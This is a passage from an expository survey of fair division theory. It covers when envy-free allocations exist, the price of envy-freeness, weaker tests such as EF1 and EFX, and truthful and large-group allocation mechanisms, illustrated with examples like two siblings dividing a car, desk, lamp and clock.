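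Losers have stronger complaints when people agree about what is valuable. *Fair in the Eyes of Others* (2019) shows that if everyone ranks the objects at random, the chance that there are two objects that all n people rank in the same order is at most n(n − 1)/2^n, which is 9% for ten people and 0.04% for 20. In a large group with such varied tastes, a loser can nearly always find somebody who would rather have the loser's object than the winner's. But a loser on a transplant list can find nobody who would rather go without a kidney than get one.

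Even before the draw, rules that use only rankings can treat someone badly to avoid slight envy. Suppose Quin values flat A at 100 and nine other flats at 0. Nine other people value flat A at 51, and each values a different one of the remaining flats at 49. If Quin gets flat A, each of the others can have a flat they value at 49 and envies Quin by only 2 points. But all ten people rank flat A first, so a rule that avoids envy for all utilities that fit the rankings must give each of them a 10% chance of it. Quin's expected utility falls from 100 to 10, while the others gain at most about 0.2 points each.

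*Egalitarianism of Random Assignment Mechanisms* (Aziz, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar example to prove that such rules can leave the worst-off person with only about 1/n of what the best lottery for the worst-off would give. A planner who knew everyone's actual utilities could give Quin a 95% chance of the flat without any ex ante envy. In the other 5% of cases she would get a flat she has no use for, and that risk is enough to stop the others from wanting her lottery. In the paper's simulations, ruling out envy based on people's actual utilities lowered the worst-off person's utility only a little, while the probabilistic serial rule lowered it more.

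## When the welfare-maximising allocation must cause envy

People often receive several goods each, as heirs do when they divide the contents of a house. The welfare-maximising allocation, the one with the largest sum of utilities, can then cause envy because there are too few goods for everyone to get some, or because some people gain much more from the goods than others do. More goods per person solve the first problem but not the second.

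In this section, a person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the goods in it, and no one makes payments until the last example. The planner maximises total value by giving each good to whoever values it most, which requires comparing one person's utility with another's. "Envy-free" means ex post envy-free except where people hold lotteries.

### When some people win nothing

Dickerson, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Rise and Fall of Fairness*, studied people who value goods at random. Suppose each person's value for each good is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other values are. Each of n people then has a 1/n chance of valuing a given good most. The chance of missing all m goods is (1 − 1/n)^m, or about e^(−m/n). About n × e^(−m/n) people therefore get nothing, and they envy everyone who got something. For 1,000 people, the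 numbers are as follows:

| Goods | People with nothing | Others whom the average person envies |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 135 | about 270 |
| 6,900 | 1 | about 125 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | about 80 |
| 50,000 | 0 | about 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 0 | about 0.004 |

With 10,000 goods and 1,000 people, almost everyone gets at least one good, but envy is still common. People value the goods they win at nearly 1 each and other people's goods at 0.5 on average, so they tend to envy anyone who has more than twice as many goods as they do. The average is ten goods per person, but luck alone leaves some people with four and others with 15.

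Dickerson and colleagues proved that the chance of any envy tends to zero if the number of goods is at least of the order n log n, where log is the natural logarithm. They assumed that everyone is equally likely to value a good most, and that people value the goods they win more, on average, than the goods they lose. On average, each person then values their own bundle more than anyone else's, and with enough goods, random variation is unlikely to reverse this. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, which is roughly 20 in this example.

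The rule fails with far fewer goods. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2018), in *When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?*, compare allocating goods to collecting cards from packets. If there are n different cards and each packet contains one at random, a collector needs about n log n packets to get them all. Similarly, the planner has to hand out about n log n goods before everyone has at least one.

Goods per person must therefore grow with the group to keep the number of people who get nothing from rising. With about 6.9 goods per person, one person in 1,000 gets nothing, which is about 1,000 people in a group of a million. Reducing that number to one takes 13.8 goods per person.

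### Other ways to divide the same goods

When the welfare-maximising allocation causes envy, another allocation may avoid it. The table shows what happens in large groups with random values. "Yes" means the chance approaches 100% as the group grows, and "no" means it approaches zero.

| Goods for n people | Does any envy-free allocation exist? | Is the welfare-maximising allocation envy-free? |
|---|---|---|
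| fewer than n | no | no |
| between n and about 1.3n | no | no |
| exactly 2n, 3n, 4n and so on | yes | only from the order of n log n |
| uneven number, below the order of n log n / log log n | no | no |
| between the orders of n log n / log log n and n log n | yes | no |
| above the order of n log n | yes | yes |

An uneven number is one that leaves a sizeable remainder when divided by n.

If there are only slightly more goods than people, too many people share a favourite for the allocation to avoid envy. For example, 1,000 people with 1,200 goods have only about 680 different favourites, so at least 320 people must do without theirs. Each of them needs at least two goods, because any single good would be worth less to them than their favourite, which someone else has. Avoiding envy would therefore take at least 1,320 goods.

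Envy is much easier to avoid when the number of goods is an exact multiple of n. Suppose a million people share three million goods. The planner lists the goods each person values at about 0.99997 or more, roughly 83 per person. In a large group, the planner can almost always give everyone three goods from their own list. Another person would envy that bundle only if they also valued all three goods at almost exactly 1. The chance of this is less than one in ten trillion for any given pair of people, and there are a trillion pairs, so probably nobody envies anyone.

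This allocation also comes within 0.003% of the largest possible total value, because every good goes to someone who values it at 0.99997 or more. The welfare-maximising allocation gains the small remainder by leaving about 50,000 people with nothing.

With one good each, a large group almost never has an envy-free allocation. With two goods each, there is a real chance that two people have the same two favourites, so Manurangsi and Suksompong first remove the troublesome goods from people's lists.

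When goods don't divide evenly among people, an envy-free allocation can be impossible. If 1,000 people share 2,500 goods, the most even split gives three goods to half of them and two to the other half. Two goods are worth at most 2, but three random goods are worth more than 2 to a given person with probability 1/6. There are 250,000 pairs of a person with two goods and a person with three, so the chance that a particular split causes no envy is at most (5/6)^250,000, or about 10^(−19,795). There are only 10^7,500 ways to hand out the goods, so almost certainly every such split causes envy. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that less even splits fail too when the group is large. A planner could restore an even split by throwing away 500 goods.

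Remainders stop mattering when there are enough goods per person. Manurangsi and Suksompong later proved that if people take turns picking their favourite remaining good, the result is almost always envy-free once the number of goods reaches the order of n log n / log log n. You prefer each of your picks to anything others pick later, so you could envy someone who picks before you only because of their first good, which is worth at most 1. After enough rounds, your advantage on the other goods outweighs it. Taking turns needs fewer goods than the welfare-maximising rule because the numbers of goods people receive differ by at most one.

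In these models, people's values for a lamp and a piano come from the same distribution. Kale, Kulkarni and Garg (2025), in *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items*, let each good have its own distribution. The welfare-maximising allocation is still almost always envy-free when the number of goods is of the order n log n, and some envy-free allocation almost always exists when the number is a multiple of n and at least 5n. The planner can also ask only a few randomly chosen people to value each good, with their number growing like the logarithm of the number of goods. This is enough to reach 90% of the largest total value, with everyone valuing their own bundle at 80% or more of anyone else's.

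### Getting honest reports without money

People have a reason to exaggerate under the welfare-maximising rule if it charges nothing. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang (2026), in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, conclude that no incentive compatible rule can always maximise total welfare without payments. Taking turns isn't strategy-proof either, because you can gain by leaving your favourite until later if you know that nobody else wants it.

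Garg, Narayan and Shen (2025), in *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division*, found a rule that gets honest reports by using lotteries:

1. The planner rescales each person's reported values so that they add up to 1. Call the rescaled value of good j b_j.
2. Each person gets a chance of good j that rises with log b_j. The planner divides any leftover chance equally among everyone.
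3. The planner draws a winner for each good separately.

If v_j is a person's true rescaled value for good j, the part of their expected utility that depends on their own report is proportional to the sum of v_j log b_j. This sum is largest when b_j = v_j for every good, so the truth is always the best report. For example, someone who values two goods at 0.2 and 0.8 gets a sum of −0.50 by telling the truth and −0.54 by claiming 0.1 and 0.9. (The rule also sets upper and lower limits on b_j, which rarely matter when there are many goods.)

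Before the draw, each person prefers their own chances to anyone else's by an amount roughly proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two people's rescaled values. The same divergence earlier measured how much extra income people with different tastes can have without causing envy. Any real difference in tastes therefore gives everyone a margin against envy. Garg and colleagues prove that if the number of goods is of order n log n, chance almost never erases this margin, so the allocation is almost always envy-free after the draw too.

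The rule gives up much welfare for honesty. Everyone's chances are close to equal, so a good often goes to someone who hardly wants it. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average winner values a good at about 0.55, compared with nearly 1 under the welfare-maximising allocation. The margin is also so thin that 1,000 people would need roughly 6,000 goods each before envy became unlikely. The order n log n doesn't show this because it leaves out the constant.

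Halpern and colleagues do better under stricter assumptions. They assume that people's values are drawn independently from the same distribution, whereas Garg and colleagues allow one person's value to be related to another's. In one of their rules, people choose in a fixed order, each taking their share of the goods all at once. The rule is strategy-proof because nobody's report affects what they can choose from. The last person gets whatever the others leave, so the planner lets the others take slightly less than an equal share to compensate. With many goods per person, the result is almost always envy-free, and its total value is at least half the maximum for any distribution of values. If three people have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total is about 93% of the maximum. For two people, Halpern and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee more than about 85%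 of the maximum for every distribution.

Another of their rules is only incentive compatible, but its total welfare approaches the maximum as the number of goods grows. Everyone ranks the goods, and each good goes to the person who ranks it highest. If other people's rankings are honest and random, your chance of getting a good depends only on where you rank it, and falls as you go down your list. You therefore do best by ranking the goods in your true order of preference. This rule is almost always envy-free too.

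### Envy in real disputes

The best evidence on real cases comes from Spliddit, a non-profit website where people could submit goods to be divided. *Fair Allocations for Smoothed Utilities* (Bai, Feige and colleagues, 2022) reports that 71% of more than 4,300 tasks submitted by July 2021 have an envy-free allocation. Among the 401 tasks with at least three times as many goods as people, the share is 93%.

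Those figures count the cases in which an envy-free allocation exists. Rules with other aims often don't choose one. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) applies two such rules to 914 Spliddit tasks. A rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on, produced envy-free allocations in 55% of them. A rule that maximises the product of everyone's utilities did so in 46%. On artificial data with random values, the same rules produced envy-free allocations in 98% and 90% of cases. The suggested explanation is that real people agree more about which goods are valuable.

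Envy is also harder to avoid when several people share a bundle. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) takes Spliddit tasks with at least four people and groups them into couples. Each couple shares one bundle, although the partners' tastes may differ. An envy-free allocation existed for only 44% of the pairings on average.

Bai and colleagues suggest why real cases do as well as they do. They start from any values, even ones designed to make envy unavoidable, and add a random bonus to some of them, as if a person liked a certain good for a private reason. If each person has somewhat more than log n of these bonuses, and there are many more than n log n goods, an envy-free allocation almost always exists. The planner can give everyone enough of the goods that carry their own bonuses to outweigh any envy from the original values.

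The welfare-maximising allocation does not benefit in the same way. Bai and colleagues point out that if one person's original value for every good exceeds another's by more than the largest possible extra, the second person receives nothing, however many goods there are.

### When some people gain much more than others

Kale and colleagues give the smallest example of this second problem. One person values each of two goods at 1, and another values each at 10. Total value is largest when the second person gets both goods, but envy-freeness requires that each person get one.

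The same thing happens in large groups. Suppose 500 people have values for each good drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and another 500 have values drawn the same way between 0 and 0.5. Someone in the second half can get a good only if everyone in the first half values it at less than 0.5, and the chance of that is 1 in 2^500. So the second half almost certainly gets nothing, even with a million goods per person.

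The planner can remove the envy by giving the second half's values twice as much weight, so that everyone is equally likely to get each good. Half the goods then go to people who value them at about 0.5, and the average value per good falls from nearly 1 to about 0.75. Halpern and colleagues report that *Envy-Free and Pareto-Optimal Allocations* (2021) uses this method, with weights that depend on each person's distribution of values.

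If the second half's values are low only because that half used a different scale, doubling them corrects the scale and loses no welfare. Economists who study the conflict usually remove such differences by assuming that everyone values the whole stock at 1, but a large conflict can remain.

Suppose 100 people share ten divisible goods. Ten of them are specialists, each of whom values a different good at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 90 people value every good at 0.1. The planner reaches the largest total value, 10, by giving each specialist the good they value and everyone else nothing.

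An envy-free allocation can reach only 1.9:

1. The 90 others care only about the total amount in a bundle. They must therefore all have the same amount, and no specialist can have more than that.
2. The ten specialists make up a tenth of the group, so together they hold at most a tenth of the goods, which is one good's worth. Call the amount they hold S.
3. The specialists' utilities add up to at most S, and the others' add up to (10 − S)/10. The total is at most 1 + 0.9S, which is largest when S = 1.

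Giving everyone a tenth of a good, with the specialists taking theirs from the good they like, reaches this limit. With √n specialists and √n goods for n people, the same steps give a largest total of √n and a largest envy-free total of 2 − 1/√n:

| People | Specialists | Largest total | Largest envy-free total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
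| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.999 | 500 |

Lotteries do not help. If the ten goods are indivisible and people hold chances of winning them, the same three steps apply with chances in place of amounts, so even ex ante envy-freeness limits the total to 1.9.

A shortage of goods per person isn't the cause either. If we replace each of the ten goods with ten indivisible units, there is one unit for each of the 100 people. A specialist values a unit of their own kind at 0.1, and the others value any unit at 0.01. In an envy-free allocation, everyone gets one unit and the total is again 1.9, while the largest possible total is still 10.

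### How large the loss can be

In *The efficiency of fair division*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues measured such losses by the *price of envy-freeness*, the largest possible ratio, for n people, between the largest total welfare and the largest envy-free total. They proved that with divisible goods it is at least of order √n and at most of order n. According to *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019), later results, published in 2011, imply that √n is the right order.

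The equal-income market allocation is enough to prove the upper limit. If everyone has a budget of 1, the goods cost n in total. Let u_i be person i's utility from what they buy, and let W be the sum of these utilities.

1. Everyone can afford 1/n of every good, so everyone's utility is at least 1/n and W is at least 1.
2. Person i spends their money on the goods that give them the most value for it. A bundle that costs P is therefore worth at most u_i × P to them.
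3. Now look at the welfare-maximising allocation at the same prices. All the bundles together cost n, so fewer than √n people have a bundle that costs more than √n. Each of these bundles is worth at most 1 to its owner, so together they are worth less than √n, which is at most √n × W.
4. Each of the other bundles costs at most √n, so it is worth at most √n × u_i to its owner. Together they are worth at most √n × W.

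The largest total is therefore less than 2√n × W. Nobody envies anybody in an equal-income market allocation, so some envy-free allocation always reaches more than 1/(2√n) of the largest total. For 100 people, this guarantees more than 5%, while the specialists' example reaches 19%.

With indivisible goods, researchers have to leave out the cases in which no envy-free allocation exists. *The price of fairness for a small number of indivisible items* (2014) proves that the price of fairness is again of the order √n when there are on the order of √n more goods than people. In *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020) show that the price can still be of the order √n in the worst case under a more lenient test, which allows envy that would disappear if one good were removed from the other person's bundle.

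These worst-case limits are a poor guide to the loss in an ordinary group. The million people who shared three million random goods lost less than 0.003% of the total. Large losses arise when a small minority cares intensely about particular goods and nearly everyone else cares mildly about all of them.

### When the conflict is unavoidable and when it fades

The welfare-maximising allocation cannot be envy-free in any of these cases:

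- There are fewer indivisible goods than people, and everyone wants every good.
- Someone does not value any good more than everyone else does, but would like some of them. This person gets nothing, apart from ties.
- Two people have the same tastes but end up with bundles that they do not value equally. For example, two people who each value three identical goods at 5 cannot both get 7.5.
- There are many people with smoothly varying tastes for divisible goods, and the planner's weights lead to unequal budgets, which the equal-income theorem rules out.

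The first three cases concern particular people, so an allocation fails the test if even one person is unlucky, whatever the size of the group. A larger group contains more people who might be unlucky, so in the random model the number of goods per person has to keep growing as the group does.

The conflict is limited when there are few kinds of goods. If everyone values the whole stock at 1, each kind of good can add at most 1 to total welfare, so the largest total is at most the number of kinds. An envy-free allocation in a group of n gives everyone at least 1/n of the value of the whole stock, so its total is at least 1. A group that shares five kinds of goods can therefore lose at most a factor of five, whatever its size. If the specialists' economy is copied a hundred times, its 10,000 people have a largest total of 1,000 and a largest envy-free total of 190, which is the same ratio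 as before.

Envy can also disappear if each additional amount benefits people less. Suppose each person's utility in the specialists' example is the logarithm of the value used so far. A planner maximising total utility must then give everyone something, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The best plan gives everyone a tenth of a good, with the specialists taking theirs from the good they like, and nobody is envious. Whether maximising total utility causes envy therefore depends on how fast utility rises with the amount received, which cannot be inferred from people's rankings of bundles.

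Money can remove the conflict without changing who gets the goods. In the original example, if each specialist keeps their whole good and pays 0.45, and the payments are shared equally, each of the other 90 people receives 0.05. Each specialist then has a utility of 0.55, compared with 0.05 in another person's place. Each of the others has 0.05, but would have −0.35 in a specialist's place, because the good is worth only 0.1 to them and the payment is 0.45. Nobody is envious, and total utility is still 10.

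## Weaker forms of the test that survive in large groups

Payments can remove envy, but heirs, schools and food banks often cannot or do not want to use them, so researchers have developed weaker versions of the test. A planner can meet most of these even in a large group, but each allows some envy that the original test rules out.

Two siblings will serve as the main example. Rosa and Sam inherit four things, which they value as follows:

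| | Car | Desk | Lamp | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Sam | 90 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The siblings' values add up across goods, and each sibling values the car more than everything else together. Whoever doesn't get the car envies the other, so no allocation is ex post envy-free.

### Envy up to one good

An allocation is *envy-free up to one good*, or EF1, if each person who envies another would stop if some single good were removed from the other's bundle. The removal is only hypothetical.

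The siblings can reach such an allocation by taking turns to pick, a procedure called *round-robin*. If Rosa goes first, she takes the car, Sam the lamp, Rosa the desk and Sam the clock. Sam values his bundle at 7 and Rosa's at 93, but hers at only 3 without the car. If Sam goes first, he gets the car and the lamp, and Rosa gets the desk and the clock. Rosa values her bundle at 30 and Sam's at 70, but his at only 10 without the car.

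Round-robin works for any number of people, as long as each person values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. You like each of your picks at least as much as anything others pick later, so you can envy someone only because of their first pick.

When the value of a bundle isn't the sum of the values of its goods, the planner can use a method that Lipton and colleagues published in 2004. The planner hands out goods one at a time, each to someone whom nobody envies. If everyone is envied, some people form a loop in which each envies the next, and the planner passes bundles around the loop until there is someone nobody envies. Any new envy comes from the last good handed over, so removing that good would eliminate it.

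EF1 is much weaker than envy-freeness when one good matters most. Sam passes the test with 7% of what he thinks the estate is worth. He would still gladly swap with Rosa, and the settlement stands only because she refuses. When nobody gets more than one good, every allocation passes. The number of envious people can also grow with the group. If n people with the same tastes take turns picking, the last may envy all the others. EF1 stays closer to the original test when everyone gets many small goods, because each good is then a small part of a bundle.

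When a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its goods, some allocation is always both EF1 and efficient. *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (Teh, 2026) shows that if the value of a good can depend on what else a person has, two people who always want more goods are still guaranteed such an allocation with seven goods or fewer, but not with eight.

### Fair chances and a limit on envy afterwards

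Aziz, Freeman and colleagues proved in *Best of Both Worlds* that there is always a lottery that is ex ante envy-free and gives an EF1 allocation whatever the draw. Letting people pick in a random order does not guarantee ex ante envy-freeness when there are three or more of them, because one flatmate can envy another before the draw, as Nia envied Pia.

Their method starts from the probabilistic serial rule, under which people "eat" their favourite remaining goods at equal speed. It then cuts each person's eating into units of time:

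1. In the first unit of time, Rosa eats half the car and then half the desk, while Sam eats half the car and then half the lamp.
2. In the second unit, Rosa finishes the desk, Sam finishes the lamp, and each then eats half the clock.
3. The planner draws one good for each person from each unit, with the shares as probabilities, and coordinates the draws so that every good goes to exactly one person.

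Here the draws can combine in only two ways, the two round-robin results, each with probability 1/2. Before the draw, Rosa expects 57.5 from her own lottery and 42.5 from Sam's, and Sam expects 51 from his own and 49 from hers. As in round-robin, the result is always EF1 because people like whatever they draw from one unit of time at least as much as anything others draw from a later unit.

The combination breaks down when the planner also wants a strong form of efficiency. Suppose Rosa has the car and the desk. She could trade Sam a 10% chance of the car for the lamp, raising her utility from 85 to 89 and his from 7 to 11. To rule out all such trades in chances, the planner can let Rosa have the car only if she also gets everything else, because the car is the good Sam values most relative to Rosa. But then Sam gets nothing, which isn't EF1. A planner who wants both EF1 and this efficiency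 must always give Sam the car. Rosa then gets at most 40 and envies Sam before the draw, since the car is worth 60 to her.

Aziz and colleagues prove the general conflict with a two-person example. They also show that any rule that avoids envy before the draw, for all utilities that fit people's rankings, must sometimes violate either EF1 or ordinary efficiency, which considers only trades of whole goods. They leave open whether a lottery that is envy-free for people's actual utilities can always be combined with EF1 and ordinary efficiency.

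A lottery that maximises the product of people's expected utilities guarantees the strong form of efficiency, but it meets only a weaker test than EF1. It gives Rosa the desk, lamp and clock for certain, and the car with probability 1/6, so Sam gets nothing in one case out of six. Few people in Sam's position would be reassured that this outcome still passes the weaker test, which lets the envious person imagine gaining one good as well as removing one from the other's bundle.

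*Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) pursues the same double aim for people who care about combinations of goods.

### Envy up to any good

A stricter test, *envy-freeness up to any good* or EFX, requires envy to disappear no matter which good we remove from the envied bundle, even the least valuable one. Both round-robin results fail it. When Sam has the car and the lamp, removing the lamp leaves the car, which Rosa values at 60, twice as much as her own bundle. The only two allocations that pass give one sibling the car and the other everything else.

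The table compares four lotteries for the siblings, all of them ex ante envy-free.

| Lottery | Rosa's average | Sam's average | Lowest possible result for either | Always true after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for the whole estate | 50 | 50 | 0 | nothing |
| Coin toss for the car, loser takes the rest | 50 | 50 | 10 | EFX |
| Coin toss for who picks first | 57.5 | 51 | 7 | EF1 |
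| Rosa gets the rest and a 1/3 chance of the car, Sam a 2/3 chance of the car | 60 | 60 | 0 | neither |

EFX comes closest to common sense about the car, since the sibling who gets it gets nothing else. But both siblings do better on average when the test applied after the draw is weaker.

For years nobody knew whether an EFX allocation always exists. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, found a counterexample with three people, a, b and c, and eight goods. There are two goods of each of the types A, B and C, and two single goods, x and y. Type A belongs to person a, and so on. The construction has two stages:

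1. People judge a bundle by the best pair in it. They like their own type with y best, then the other two types together, then their own type with x. Apart from relabelling, only one allocation is then EFX. Person a gets A and y, b gets B, both Cs and x, and c gets A and B.
2. The values then change so that a prefers the triple B, C, x to any pair, and b and c have matching preferences. Removing one C from b's bundle leaves exactly that triple, so a still envies b and the allocation fails. No other allocation takes its place. Every such triple needs x, so only one person can hold one, and the other two must then hold pairs that leave no place for y.

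The researchers found the first version of this counterexample by computer search, then worked out a proof that people can check by hand. For three people, no counterexample has fewer than eight goods. With n people, a counterexample exists whenever there are at least n + 5 goods. Earlier work had proved that EFX allocations always exist with at most n + 3 goods. The case of n + 4 goods is settled only for three people.

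These results concern values that do not simply add up. In the counterexample, goods can have overlapping uses, as two maps of the same town do, and a bundle is worth the total value of the different uses it covers. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026) is therefore broader than the theorem. When values add up, as they do for Rosa and Sam, an EFX allocation always exists for three people, and the question is open for four or more. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (2026) lists the other cases in which researchers have proved existence for values that add up:

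- Any number of people have at most three different sets of values between them.
- Every good has one of only two possible values.
- Four people share at most nine goods.

For any number of people with such values, some allocation also gives everyone at least 61.8% of what EFX requires. He and Tao proved in *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) that with unpleasant tasks instead of goods, EFX can be impossible for any group size of four or more, even when each person's total burden is the sum of the burdens of their tasks.

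A planner can always achieve EFX by holding some goods back. According to Akrami and colleagues, a planner dividing goods among n people never needs to hold back more than n − 2 of them, whatever people's tastes. This limit is one good for three people, and 998 goods for 1,000 people sharing 2,000 goods. Most large groups may need to hold back far fewer. The counterexamples for large groups come from copying one of the three people and adding goods that only the copies want, so they show that EFX can fail in a large group but not that it often does.

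EFX is harder to guarantee with a picking order fixed before anyone's tastes are known. *First In, Last Out* (Anholcer, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) considers people who each rank m goods in any order and value them at m, m − 1 and so on down to 1. With five or more people and more than two goods per person, no fixed order guarantees an EFX allocation. The limit rises to about 4.5 goods per person if people sit in a line and compare themselves only with their neighbours.

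Under round-robin with T rounds in a large group, envy is certain to disappear only after we remove any set of about √(2T) goods from the envied bundle. That is about 14 of 100 goods, or 141 of 10,000. Longer drafts require removing more goods, but a smaller share of the bundle. Reversing the picking order in every other round helps little in a large group.

### When people see only their own bundle

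EF1 and EFX ignore part of another person's bundle. *Interim envy-freeness* instead limits what people know. Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Kyropoulou (2021), in *On Interim Envy-Free Allocation Lotteries*, assume that everyone knows the lottery and sees their own bundle after the draw, but not what the others got. The lottery is interim envy-free if, for every person i, every other person k and every bundle S that i might get,

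u_i(S) ≥ the average of u_i(x_k), given that x_i = S.

The condition is stronger than ex ante envy-freeness, because averaging it over the bundles i might get gives the ex ante condition. It is weaker than ex post envy-freeness, which must hold for every actual allocation and so also holds on average.

It doesn't help Rosa and Sam, because the interim and ex post tests are the same when there are only two people.

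With a third sibling, Tess, the two tests can differ. Suppose each sibling gets one of the car, the desk and the lamp. Rosa now values the car at 10, the desk at 6 and the lamp at 0, Sam values them at 10, 0 and 6, and Tess likes all three equally. Rosa and Sam both like the car best, so no allocation is ex post envy-free. But the following lottery is interim envy-free:

| Probability | Rosa | Sam | Tess |
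|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | desk | car | lamp |
| 1/3 | desk | lamp | car |
| 1/3 | car | lamp | desk |

When Rosa gets the desk, Sam and Tess are equally likely to have the car, so each of their bundles is worth only 5 to her on average. Sam is in the same position when he gets the lamp.

Some groups have no interim envy-free lottery. When values are additive, the right-hand sides of person i's condition, summed over everyone in the group, equal i's value for the whole stock. Every bundle that i might get must therefore be worth at least 1/n of the stock to them. This is impossible when there are fewer prizes than people, because losers get nothing. If 100 people compete for one prize worth v, a loser thinks that each other person has it with probability 1/99. The loser's interim envy of each person is v/99, which shrinks as the group grows. With 50 prizes, that envy is about v/2, and it stays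 there when prizes and people increase in proportion.

Caragiannis and colleagues also show that when n people get one good each, the best interim envy-free lottery can have total utility lower than the maximum by a factor of order n. They give fast methods for finding the best such lottery, and show that payments can achieve more under this test than under ordinary envy-freeness.

Interim envy-freeness keeps the original complaint, since people still compare whole bundles. But it lasts only while people don't know what others received. Once Rosa sees Sam driving the car, she prefers his bundle to hers. The test therefore suits confidential awards better than houses or school places.

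### Envy that shrinks as the group grows

A planner can also aim for almost no envy before the draw and rely on the size of the group to reduce the envy that remains. Workable rules already tend this way because people have private information, but the planner still needs a rule that works in a finite group with a fixed stock, where people may lie.

Suppose 1,000 people have Rosa's original tastes and 1,000 have Sam's. They share 1,000 cars, 1,000 desks, 1,000 lamps and 1,000 clocks, and nobody can use two of the same thing. The planner could offer everyone the same two options, based on the last lottery in the table of four:

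- a desk, a lamp, a clock and a 1/3 chance of a car;
- a 2/3 chance of a car and nothing else.

People like Rosa value the first option at 60 and the second at 40, and people like Sam value them at 40 and 60. Nobody is envious before the draw. On average, the choices use up exactly 1,000 cars, but independent draws would typically miss that total by about 20.

The generalised random priority mechanism with budgets, from Hashimoto, deals with this as follows:

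1. Everyone reports their tastes, and the planner puts them in a random order.
2. For each person, the planner uses the other people's reports to estimate the overall mix of tastes. The person's menu is the one that a continuum with that mix would offer.
3. The planner goes down the list and gives each person their favourite option on their menu. An option counts as available only if the stock could cover every possible result of its lottery, whatever that person had reported.

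Step 3 ensures that the mechanism never gives out more goods than there are. Honesty is always best because people's own reports affect neither their menu nor what is available to them. The drawback is a little waste and unfairness at the end of the list. In the example, the cars would run out on average before the last 17 people or so, about 0.8% of the group, who would get nothing. With 100 times as many people and goods, the share would be about 0.08%. Efficiency and the absence of envy before the draw are therefore only approximate.

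Echenique and colleagues reversed these priorities in November 2026. Their mechanism for people who need several indivisible goods is always efficient, and honesty is only approximately a best choice. It works in four steps:

1. Before seeing any reports, the planner describes a *reference economy*, which consists of the share of people with each type and the amount of each good per head.
2. The planner chooses an efficient, ex ante envy-free division of the reference economy as the target. There are always positive *welfare weights*, one for each type, for which the target has the largest possible weighted sum of utilities. The planner fixes these weights for good.
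3. People report their types. The planner finds every way of handing out the actual goods that maximises the weighted sum of reported utilities.
4. Among the lotteries over these allocations, the planner chooses the one that comes closest to the target on average. People who report the same type get the same chances.

In the example, the weights are 3 for people like Rosa and 2 for people like Sam. A car counts for 180 whoever gets it (3 × 60 or 2 × 90), and every other good counts for more when it goes to someone like Rosa. Everyone like Rosa therefore gets a desk, a lamp and a clock, and any division of the cars is equally good. To match the target, the planner gives cars to 333 people like Rosa with probability two-thirds and to 334 with probability one-third. The remaining cars go to people like Sam.

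The mechanism draws only from complete allocations of the actual goods, so it never hands out more than the stock. This matters when people receive several goods, because lotteries that look feasible one by one may not be feasible together, as in Cole and Tao's example. Echenique and colleagues give an example with two students and two rooms over four years. One student is equally likely to spend all four years in either room. The other switches rooms every year and is equally likely to start in either. Each room houses one student per year on average, but no allocation can satisfy both lotteries.

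The result is also efficient before the draw, judged by people's reports. All the weights are positive, so any lottery that made someone better off and nobody worse off would raise the weighted sum, which is already as large as possible.

Envy and the gains from lying are small only when the actual group resembles the reference economy. Let e be the distance between the two, measured by the shares of types and the goods per head, and let N be the number of people. In a large enough group that is close enough to the reference economy, both are at most

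C × (e + 1/N),

where C depends on the reference economy but not on N. If the people are a random sample from the expected population, e typically shrinks like 1/√N. With 10,000 people, the chance that the shares of types are more than 0.05 away from the reference is at most 4%. Honesty is then nearly a best choice even if other people lie, as long as the reports as a whole remain close to the reference.

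The planner has to know the reference economy in advance. If the actual mix of tastes is very different, the mechanism is still feasible and efficient, but the theorem puts no limit on envy or on the gains from lying. Hashimoto's planner needs to know only how tastes are distributed in each possible state of the world, and infers the state from the reports.

| | Hashimoto | Echenique and colleagues |
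|---|---|---|
| Exact in groups of any size | stays within the stock, honesty is best | stays within the stock, efficient |
| Approximate in large groups | efficient, no envy before the draw | honesty is best, no envy before the draw |
| What the planner must know | how tastes are distributed in each state | the mix of tastes and the goods per head |

Echenique and colleagues describe independent work by Alex Citanna and Mich Tvede, dated October 2026, as the closest to theirs. Citanna and Tvede allow people to start with their own property, and they judge fairness by what people gain and give up in trade. They too find mechanisms that are approximately incentive compatible, but they rely on the best allocation usually being unique, whereas many allocations tie for the best in the example with the cars.

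Both mechanisms keep the appeal of a fair lottery, since nobody would gain much from taking another person's chances. But almost none of this stability remains after the draw. In the example, 333 people like Sam get nothing, the 667 who get a car envy those who got one of everything, and the 667 people like Rosa without a car envy everyone who has one. About five people in six are therefore envious, though nobody was before the draw.

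### People who arrive over time

All these rules assume that the planner knows who is there before handing anything out. A food bank may have to serve one town before it knows how many people are waiting in the next. *Sequential Fair Allocation* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with a fixed stock of divisible goods and people who arrive in T rounds. It measures ex post envy, so no lottery is involved.

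Suppose a truck has 12 boxes of food. Two people are waiting at the first stop, and one or two will be at the second. If the driver gives the first two people three boxes each and only one more person comes, six boxes are left. The driver can give that person three and waste three, or give all six and make the first two envious. If the driver gives the first two people four boxes each and two more people come, those two get only two boxes each and envy the first two.

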